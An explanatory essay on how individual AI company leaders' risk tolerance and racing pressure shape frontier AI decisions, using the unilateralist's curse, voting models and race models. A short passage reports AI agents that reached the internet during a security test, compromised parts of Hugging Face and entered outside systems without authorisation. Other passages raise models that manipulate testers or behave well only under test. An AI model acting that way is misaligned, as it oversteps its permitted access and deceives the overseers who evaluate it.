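# Reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking in AI development through shared governance

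## What is idiosyncratic risk-taking in AI development?

Idiosyncratic risk-taking in AI development means that one decision-maker accepts a danger because of their own estimate of it, risk tolerance or private stake, when the people who would be harmed would refuse it. Scholars of AI governance have not settled on a term for this problem, and "idiosyncratic risk" means something else in finance. The decision-makers lead frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time. The dangers range from models that help someone make a biological weapon to models that improve themselves and escape human control.

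These leaders are few, and nobody outside their companies chose them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making such decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). A few months later, he spoke of "a certain randomness" in how people end up running companies that grow so fast (Fortune, 2026). If chance partly determines who leads these companies, it also partly determines the hopes and appetites for risk that guide them.

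### Personal sources and racing pressure

Comparing the expected gain and loss from a risky step separates the causes of idiosyncratic risk-taking. Suppose that, compared with not taking the step, the decision-maker gains G if it goes well and loses L if it ends in disaster, and that the probability of disaster is p. The step looks worthwhile when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is less than G/(G + L). So G/(G + L) is the highest chance of disaster the person will accept. Someone who counts the loss as 99 times the gain accepts at most a 1% chance.

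A leader may get p wrong. Plain ignorance is an unlikely explanation at the leading companies. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calls it untenable, noting that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25%. Overconfidence is more plausible, since a leader can accept that the technology is dangerous in general and still think that his own engineers will manage it. Häggström suspects that there is such a "we can handle it" culture inside the companies.

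Two leaders who agree on p may still accept different levels of risk, because they weigh the loss differently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the largest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that humanity faces other mortal threats and that AI might save it from some of them. Häggström, who discusses the proposal, declines to name his own figure but puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. Companies rarely state their tolerance as a number. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They have increasingly based these thresholds on what a model can do, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds it unclear whether such thresholds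 keep the risk acceptable.

A private stake increases the risk a person will accept by raising G, the gain. If the gain is ten times larger and everything else stays the same, a person who accepted a 1% risk will accept about 9%, with no change in belief or temperament. The sums at stake are large. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that observers expected a value of more than $1 trillion when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It also reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Besides money, a founder may also care about being first.

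Racing pressure, by contrast, is the incentive to cut back on safety because a rival may get ahead, and it affects prudent and reckless leaders alike. It lowers the value of "leaving it alone" in the sum above, because if a rival will take the same step anyway, holding back forfeits the gain and avoids little of the danger. A rough way to tell the two causes apart is to imagine a person of ordinary judgement, with no special stake, in the same post. If that person would decide differently, the cause was personal rather than competitive.

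OpenAI gave a clear example when it revised its safety rules in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The exception depends on what a competitor has done, so a new chief executive would face the same temptation. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how this can escalate. When one competitor accepts more risk, the others must do the same or drop out, and their response pushes the first to accept even more.

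Economists would look for an equilibrium here, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Two companies might each prefer that both go slowly, yet each might do better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Both then speed up, and neither can improve its position by slowing down alone. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) may become a trap of this kind, and cites nuclear arms races and antibiotic resistance as precedents.

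Idiosyncratic and competitive causes mix in practice. Häggström offers four explanations for why the companies press on despite the risks. The belief that someone else will do it anyway is purely racing pressure, while the "we can handle it" culture reflects personal or at least company-wide judgement. Short-term market incentives could be either, depending on whether they threaten the firm or enrich its leaders. The conviction that one's own company must build the technology before less trustworthy people do is the hardest to classify, because it is a personal belief that produces a race. By Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI later helped lead to Anthropic and xAI. He thinks all four explanations hold to some degree, but concedes that he is speculating about other people's psychology. The distinction still matters for remedies,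 because a board that can overrule a rash chief executive does little about a race, and a leader who would run the same risk without rivals is little affected by an agreement with them.

### One step, five developers

Suppose five developers can each take some step, such as training a much more capable model, and all agree that it has a 5% chance of causing disaster. They differ only in how much risk they will accept.

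| Developer | Highest risk accepted | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | refuses |
| B | 2% | refuses |
| C | 3% | refuses |
| D | 4% | refuses |
| E | 10% | proceeds |

A vote would stop the step by four to one, and so would a rule that followed the middle tolerance (3%) or even the average (4%). But nobody holds a vote, so E goes ahead, and all five and everyone else face a 5% chance of disaster. The example does not depend on error or greed. If E were replaced with a second C, the step would not happen, so by the test above the cause is personal. Where developers also disagree about the probability, the unilateralist's curse adds to the problem. Because any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, such steps happen too often.

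Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes a similar argument about medians and extremes, but about a taste for authoritarian rule. Few leaders of democracies have this trait, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to have it than a leader picked at random. The same reasoning favours C over a random draw from the five, which would pick E one time in five. But the reasoning only holds if the trait is rare within the group. Founders of AI companies may be more hopeful or more daring than the public, which would make the median founder an outlier too. The public might refuse a 1% risk, in which case even A accepts more risk than the people who would bear it.

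The example also treats the step as a single event, but real developers take many. Häggström notes that if a tolerance of 2% applied separately to each new model from each company, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. Aaronson's figure refers to AI development as a whole, so a leader who applied it to every product would be taking a far larger risk than Aaronson accepts.

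The comparison breaks down in finance, where idiosyncratic or specific risk is the risk peculiar to one asset, such as the loss of a patent. An investor can remove most of it by holding many assets. If one of 25 equal holdings becomes worthless, the portfolio loses 4%. But Harry Markowitz, who worked out the mathematics, stressed in an interview with UBS that enough diversification makes risk go away only when the risks are uncorrelated. If a disaster strikes everyone at once, no other holding can make up the loss. Spreading AI development over more companies can even increase the risk. If all five developers took the step, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a common disaster, the combined chance would be about 23%. Idiosyncratic risk-taking in AI development refers to an unusual decision whose harm could fall on everyone.

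### Who decides, and who cannot refuse

A frontier developer makes at least three decisions that can put outsiders at risk: starting a training run, using the resulting model inside the company, and releasing it. Public debate tends to focus on release, which comes late. Häggström, drawing on the evaluation group METR, observes that a company must give its own testers access to a model before it can test it, so some internal use always precedes the results. A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers before anyone else.

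At OpenAI, a few people have controlled the formal procedure. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August the company was rewriting it and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The pause was also OpenAI's own decision. Anthropic's founders have kept similar control over their company. They collectively vote one special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

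Outsiders can decline to buy the product, but that does not take them out of danger. The cost that reaches them is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Polluted air is the usual example. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that the harm from frontier AI might exceed what a developer could ever pay in compensation, which weakens the ordinary legal remedy: a company can lose everything it owns, and any damage beyond that costs it nothing more. Leaders would of course die in a true catastrophe along with everyone else, so they do have a reason to care. But it is a small part of the whole. To one person a one-in-a-million chance of death is close to negligible, while the same chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. (Häggström, who does this sum, hesitates to rest a moral prohibition on it alone,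 since multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss is a disputed procedure.)

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers for permission to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Altman, he remarks, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. However, informed consent as practised in medicine does not carry over easily to AI development. Giving every person a veto would block all large projects, but without a veto some people bear risks they have not agreed to. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through elections in which a well-informed public votes after a campaign centred on AI risk. No such election had taken place when he wrote.

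The question became urgent in 2026. According to Business Standard, OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents, which carry out long tasks without constant supervision, had reached the internet during a security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a software platform; Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems without authorisation. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Within the month, the heads of five leading developers had called for slower progress, by Cyprus Mail's count in *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

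### The costs of caution

The cautious majority can still be wrong. It may refuse a risk that it ought to take and deprive people of the benefits, for example by delaying a medicine for years. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how regulation might change the behaviour of AI companies, argues that society probably prefers companies to take the risk when the danger is low and skipping safety measures saves a great deal of time. Amodei still expects AI to help humanity on balance. Cyprus Mail reports that President Trump and many investors see rapid progress as vital to American strength, and that Trump argues a slowdown would benefit only China.

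An unusual judgement can also be correct. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in proposals to slow AI development, but in September 2026 he made such a proposal himself. He says the models had changed, which may well be true, but those who worried earlier were at least asking the right question before most of the industry did. How far this defends an outlier depends on why the outlier disagrees. An unusual estimate of p may rest on better evidence, which others can check. An unusual tolerance for risk is harder to call correct or incorrect, so the dispute becomes about whose tolerance should count. If the disagreement comes from a private stake, other people have no reason to defer to the outlier.

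A careful outlier cannot protect everyone as easily as a careless one can endanger them. In the example of the five developers, the risk stays at 5% even if A refuses the step, because E has already taken it. This weakens the argument that individual control makes policy more varied and so offers a chance that someone will do better if the common course leads to disaster.

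## Why can the most optimistic developer decide for everyone?

The five developers in the example above agreed about the danger and differed only in how much of it they would accept. Now suppose that all five would refuse any step with more than a 3% chance of disaster, but each has to estimate that chance alone. The true chance is 5%, and their estimates are 8%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 2%. The average estimate is correct and four of the five hold back, but the developer who estimated 2% goes ahead. The decision falls to whoever most underestimates the risk, even though none of the five is greedy or unusually tolerant of risk.

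*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem, the unilateralist's curse, mathematically and compares it with the winner's curse in auctions. If several firms bid for an oil field and their estimates of its worth are right on average, the firm with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Overpaying becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. Misjudging a dangerous step, unlike overbidding, harms everyone, not just the actor who made the mistake. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, reportedly because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

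### The chance that somebody goes ahead

The step has a true value, V*, which is positive if the step would leave the world better off and negative if it would leave it worse off. In terms of the earlier sum, V* is (1 − p)G − pL, where p is now the true probability of disaster and G and L now include everybody's gains and losses. Any one of N actors can take the step alone. They all want to take it only if V* is positive, but none of them knows V*. Each sees an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and have the same distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

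Suppose the step is harmful, so V* is below zero. An actor holds back if V* + d is not above zero, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The chance of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − F(−V*)^N.

If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, a single actor takes the harmful step in 15.9% of cases. The chance rises to 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four and 57.8% with five. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the chance approaches certainty as N grows, because the chance that all N actors refrain is a number below one multiplied by itself N times, which shrinks towards zero. The only exception is a step so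 bad that no possible error could make it look good.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* shows the same problem in a simpler case without a bell curve. Ten organisations each have a 90% chance of judging correctly whether a project would do good. If the project is harmful and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead with it.

The actors in the model are altruists, so selfishness plays no part in the result. Each is as likely to guess too low as too high, so they aren't optimists either. The bias arises because only the highest estimate counts, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Among five errors drawn from the standard bell curve, the largest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above zero.

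The example measures value in units of the actors' own error, so V* = −1 describes a step whose harm equals one standard deviation of their estimates. If the science is immature and everyone's errors double, the same step behaves like one with V* = −0.5, and the chance that at least one of five actors takes it rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A step with V* = −3 looks bad to nearly everyone and goes ahead in fewer than 1% of cases. The curse is therefore stronger when the harm is moderate or poorly understood than when it is obvious.

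### Votes and vetoes

The table uses the same assumptions to compare decision rules. For each rule, it gives the chance that five actors will take a harmful step and the chance that they will take an equally beneficial one.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Majority (three of five) | 3.1% | 96.9% |
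| Unanimity (each has a veto) | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A majority vote removes most of the danger and gives up very little, because it follows the middle estimate, which one wild guess cannot move far. The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 works the same way. Under this theorem, if voters are each right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment, and it becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

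Vetoes stop nearly every harmful step, but they also stop the good one in 57.8% of cases, the same rate at which free action lets the harmful one through. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes unanimity as the same problem in reverse, with the most pessimistic actor deciding for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat such "spoiling" as part of the curse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes there reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest mistake about what is best for the world.

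Majority rule treats approving a harmful step and blocking a good one as equally bad. A stricter rule makes sense if a harmful step does far more damage than a good step does good. In the model, requiring four votes instead of three lowers the chance of approving a harmful step from 3.1% to 0.3%, but it also lowers the chance of approving a good one from 96.9% to 81.9%. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, this change is worthwhile once the harm is a little over five times the benefit. Going from four votes to five is worthwhile only when the harm is about 150 times the benefit. Some people would accept a five-vote rule for a step that might end in extinction, but it would be strange to apply it to every product release.

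The model probably overstates the harm of a veto in one respect, because it treats the decision as final. A group that wrongly blocks a step can reconsider it a year later with better evidence and lose only the year, whereas it can't undo an irreversible step. But a permanent veto-holder who is pessimistic by temperament may block the step again the next year. Anyone who drafts voting rules for a joint AI project also has to weigh the risk of repeated vetoes against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

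### When everyone makes the same mistake

The most doubtful assumption in these calculations is that the actors' errors are independent. If all five actors rely on the same faulty study, they will err in the same direction. The next table repeats the calculation for the harmful step, with V* = −1, when the errors are partly or wholly shared.

| Rule for five actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
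|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| Majority (three of five) | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 1.5% | 15.9% |

Correlation between the actors' errors weakens the curse, because five actors who think alike are less likely to include an unusually optimistic one. But at a correlation of 0.5, majority rule lets through more than three times as many harmful steps as it does when errors are independent, though it still does much better than free action. When the errors are identical, all five actors make the same decision, so the choice of rule makes no difference. Vetoes also block fewer good steps as correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.5, unanimity lets the good step through in 58.6% of cases instead of 42.2%.

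Voters can make the same mistake even in a secret ballot. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still err together because they read the same evidence and learned the same methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members of expert panels often base their votes on shared evidence, and that all courtroom juries arguably do. Adding members to such a panel helps it read the evidence correctly, but does not help if the evidence is misleading. AI developers face the same problem because they hire from one another, read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If a model behaves well under test and badly afterwards, every company that trusts the test will make the same error.

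A shared bias does more damage than correlated noise. Suppose all five actors overrate a step by one unit, perhaps because the whole industry is overconfident that it can handle the consequences. A step with V* = −1 then looks neutral on average, and each actor has a 50% chance of favouring it. The step goes ahead 97% of the time under free action, 50% under majority vote and about 3% under unanimity. Voting can correct individual errors, but it can correct a shared bias only if some of the voters don't hold it.

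### Ways of lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act out of concern for the common good. Under it, anyone who could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, until the group can be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to achieve this, which require different amounts of communication and trust.

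The most direct remedy is shared deliberation. The actors pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides, and often the disagreement disappears. In the five-actor example, acting on the average of the estimates would let the harmful step through in 1.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% under a majority vote, because a vote doesn't capture how strongly each person is for or against. But actors may not know who else is in a position to act, and communication takes time. Sometimes the disputed step is releasing information, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a way of making a virus more dangerous, and consulting widely would come close to publishing it. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same arguments.

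An actor who cannot consult anyone can discount their own estimate of a step's value, as experienced bidders do in auctions. The actor's choice only makes a difference if nobody else takes the step, which implies that the others all judged it less favourably. So the actor should ask what the step is worth assuming their own estimate is the highest, and go ahead only if the answer is still positive.

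Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be when steps are as often good as bad (V* itself follows a standard bell curve) and all actors use the same cut-off. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors the best cut-off is 0.54, and with four it is about 1. Without communicating, four actors who raise their cut-off from 0 to 1 reduce the chance that a harmful step (V* = −1) is taken from 49.9% to 8.8%, while the chance that a good step (V* = +1) is taken falls only from 99.9% to 93.8%.

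This calculation is hard to do correctly in practice, because people do not know how many others face the same choice or how reliable anyone's judgement is, and value seldom comes as a single number. Bostrom and his co-authors themselves doubt that the method is usually feasible. A cruder version may still be useful. A developer who notices that several capable rivals could have taken a step but have not should at least ask what those rivals might know.

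The remaining approach changes people's conduct but not their beliefs. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If everyone in a group of five agreed that only the tallest person may decide, the chance of the harmful step would fall from 57.8% to 15.9%, because only one person's error would count instead of the largest of five. Nobody would accept such a rule, so the paper suggests three more plausible ones. People can follow existing laws and customs where these prevent solitary action. They can hold a majority vote and respect the result. If they cannot communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and act on that guess, though this works less well because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Existing law leaves a gap in international matters, because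 if each country decides for itself, the most permissive country takes the place of the most optimistic person.

Voting also raises the question of who should vote. The simplest electorate is everyone who is able to take the step. But this leaves out people who could have built the capacity and chose not to because they thought the project a bad idea, a problem that applies well to AI. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine three actors, two of whom favour a step that almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose. It may then be morally better to count the millions. Conversely, if one of five countries wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four might reasonably exclude it, since it wants influence over them and offers them none in return. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open, and any scheme for sharing control over AI will have to answer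 them.

### The case for dissenters

Under the principle of conformity, some admirable people would have had to do nothing. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed it. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American records of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Galileo, who should have obeyed the Church on a plain reading of the principle, and they admit that this is embarrassing for their argument.

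They have several replies. We may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did harm. Scholars in earlier centuries may also have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards solitary action partly made up for it. In Ellsberg's case, the result depends on who votes, since the American public might have approved of the leak even if his colleagues did not. The working paper also raises the possibility that centuries of scientific daring amount to one large gamble that succeeded by luck, in which case the good results are little evidence that it was wise.

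These explanations lead to different advice. If the past was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If solitary action was making up for excessive deference that still persists, removing the curse alone would make matters worse. Bostrom and his co-authors think that the bias towards conformity has weakened in science, where originality wins prizes. The same seems true of AI companies, whose investors and engineers admire people who move first.

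In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle to progress, because dissenters already face punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. His examples of dissenters include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

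The list weakens the principle less than it seems to. Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose aims they rejected, not people who shared their goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Semmelweis proposed something cheap that any hospital could try and abandon. Petrov declined to start a catastrophe, and a rule that requires several approvals before a missile launch allows for refusals like his. None of them took an irreversible risk with everyone's lives against the judgement of equally well-meaning colleagues. Hornbein allows for caution in areas such as weapons technology, though he thinks that people there already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. He advises arguing from specific harms rather than from a general suspicion of lone action. That is sound where the harms are known, but it offers little help with a technology whose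 harms are in dispute.

One reader answered him with the formula "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should form their own views but consult the others before doing anything important. This keeps most of the value of dissent. A group judges better when its members think independently, and the calculations on correlated errors support this, since a majority vote becomes much less reliable when voters copy one another.

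A more practical objection is that society already deals with the curse in most areas. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think is worthless will probably fail, but society benefits from having many people try. In both cases, institutions put individual overconfidence to good use and limit the damage it does.

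Armstrong argues that this protection is missing in three kinds of case. These are rare extreme disasters, which leave little experience to learn from, areas without effective regulation, and new technologies, which usually arrive before the rules. In the 1920s, for example, governments were not equipped to stop leaded petrol, so its designers should have taken more care themselves. He wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, fell into all three categories. His reply therefore limits the scope of the curse without exempting AI developers. He also singled out large technology companies, because they can give an innovation to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it. Legislators have since begun to regulate AI, but for the extreme risks there is still no equivalent of the long series of trials a new drug must pass.

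Conformity can also strengthen the wrong group. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who have formed a cartel that any one of them could break. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to defer to one another. If a few leading AI companies agreed to act only by common consent, they might be safer, but they might also become a cartel. Here too, much depends on whether anyone outside the group has a vote.

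### Would rational actors escape?

The actors in the basic model naively act on their own estimates without considering why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that informal discussions usually leave this out, and that altruists who reason properly would behave differently even without knowing one another's opinions.

In an example adapted from the working paper, five actors each see a light that is green or red. If the step is good, each light has a 75% chance of being green; if it is harmful, each has a 75% chance of being red. Good and harmful steps are equally likely and equally important. If everyone follows their own light, 76% of harmful steps go ahead. Suppose one actor sees a green light and assumes that the others will follow theirs. Her choice matters only if nobody else acts, which means the other four lights are red. In that case, the chance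 that the step is good is under 4%, so she should hold back.

But if all five reason like this, nobody ever acts, whatever the lights show. She then learns nothing from the others' inaction and should trust her own light after all. The solution is for each actor with a green light to act only some of the time, about 43% with these numbers. Acting and holding back are then equally good for each of them, so nobody gains by changing. Armstrong proved more generally in 2012 that the best strategy identical actors can all share, when they cannot communicate, is an equilibrium.

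This reduces the curse but does not remove it. In the example, a harmful step still goes ahead in 43% of cases, compared with 76% before, and a good one in 86%. A majority vote among the same five does better on both counts, letting the harmful step through in 10% of cases and the good one in 90%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reaches the same conclusion about voting. Reasoning in isolation is a poor substitute for asking the others, and it requires each actor to trust that the others are reasoning the same way.

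AI developers would have particular trouble treating others' inaction as evidence of disapproval, because a company may be inactive for lack of the chips, money or skill to take the step. The leading developer also often has no equally capable rival whose restraint could serve as a warning.

### How well AI companies fit the model

The resemblance is close in some ways. Several developers can take similar steps, no one can stop the others, and for many dangers one failure is enough. A speaker said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that "for a lot of risks we're only as safe as the least safe model". Insiders also disagree widely about the danger, and at least some think it is high. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted one who put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade and said that nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for making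 superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, act as intended.

The assumption of altruism fits less well, since companies have shareholders and their leaders have fortunes and reputations at stake. The curse still matters, however. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues observe that a self-interested actor can go wrong in two ways: what is good for the actor may be bad for everyone else, and the actor may overestimate its own gain. The same scatter of estimates contributes to the second mistake, and the first adds to the risk. The altruistic model therefore probably understates the chance that a company will take a harmful step. Self-interest is a bigger problem for the remedies, because the principle of conformity is meant for people who want the best for everyone, and a company that wants to win has no reason to discount its estimate for everyone's benefit.

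Some critics doubt that the curse applies to AI development. Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025) prompted a debate in which one participant described the dispute over AI as an ordinary disagreement about facts and values. On this view, the people who press ahead merely expect less danger or care more about the benefits, and they bear much of the risk themselves. As a test, he suggested that if the companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would be lobbying for it, and he knew of no such lobbying. A year later, however, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause work on frontier models, and the appeals of September 2026 followed. These calls do not fully meet his test, because calling for the option to slow down is easier than accepting a binding limit.

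The critic's distinction between facts and values is still useful. An ordinary disagreement about facts is enough to cause the unilateralist's curse if one actor can go ahead alone. Jury theorems apply only where one answer is correct independently of the vote, so they give no reason to trust a majority when developers disagree about values, such as how much risk to accept. A vote then only settles whose preferences count, which is another reason to ask people outside the companies.

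Of the model's assumptions, the one that fits AI development worst is that V* is the same whoever acts. AI developers often trust themselves more than their rivals, as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which greater fear of disaster makes an actor more willing to move first if it believes itself safer than its rival. But the mechanism is different. In the original model, an actor who expects more harm is more likely to hold back, and the trouble comes from the one who expects least, whereas here the most worried developer may be the most eager to move first.

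## Why would a company that fears disaster still race?

A company's leaders can believe that their work might end in disaster, wish that everyone would slow down, and still go as fast as they can. Pride or greed may explain some of this. But formal models show that people who calculate carefully and have ordinary judgement may do the same, because racing pressure changes what one company's caution can achieve. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) described an early version of the problem, and later work often starts from that paper.

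### Trading safety for speed

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

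Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra danger subtracts only 0.005, because the team's own safety level matters only in the half of cases where it wins. Both teams therefore keep lowering s until it reaches 0.5, where the loss from a further reduction equals the gain. The race then ends in disaster half the time, although both teams would have preferred for both to take full precautions.

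With n equally ignorant teams, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from this formula and its counterparts for better-informed teams.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
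| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous and less enmity makes it safer, so Armstrong and colleagues favour building trust between teams and merging them. The one exception they found is that extra teams can reduce the risk slightly if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

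More surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. In the table, knowing everyone's position is safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, it is more dangerous, and the risk is 42% rather than 33%.

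These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once. A team cannot reward a rival's caution with caution of its own, so it can use information about the rival only to work out how much risk it must take to win.

Whether developers take care also depends on the length of the race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers who copy the most successful strategies. In a short race for a large prize, with careless developers working one and a half times as fast as careful ones, developers as a group do better by being careful once carelessness carries more than a 33% risk of a ruinous setback. But carelessness still spreads unless that risk exceeds 78%. Han and colleagues report that the same pattern holds when competitors share the setback. In a long race, where the gains along the way outweigh the final prize, careful strategies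 tend to spread if the risk of a setback or of being caught is high enough. The simulation counts only the developers' gains and losses, so the 33% figure doesn't show how much risk the public should accept.

### When the disaster cancels out

In both of these models, at least one competitor holds back if the risk is high enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, the finance scholar David Tan argues that in the last stage of a race, every competitor may press on however large the disaster would be.

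Tan considers two rivals, either of whom could now launch an artificial general intelligence. As before, let p be the chance of disaster, G the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it does not. Launching also costs I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- for the leader, (1 − p)G − pL − I;
- for the follower, −pL.

The follower gets no prize and still suffers the disaster if there is one. The term pL is therefore the same in both payoffs and cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − p)G is greater than I, however large the disaster would be.

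If p = 20%, G = 30, L = 100 and I = 10, the leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither launched. If the disaster is ten times worse (L = 1,000), the leader can expect to lose 186 and the follower 200, so the advantage of going first is still 14.

When L is 100, a rival will launch first for any prize above 12.5, but the launch is worth making for its own sake only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it. If L is 1,000, the upper figure rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. Even with L at 100, a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait for a prize of 62.5, and Tan's planner leaves out everyone outside the race.

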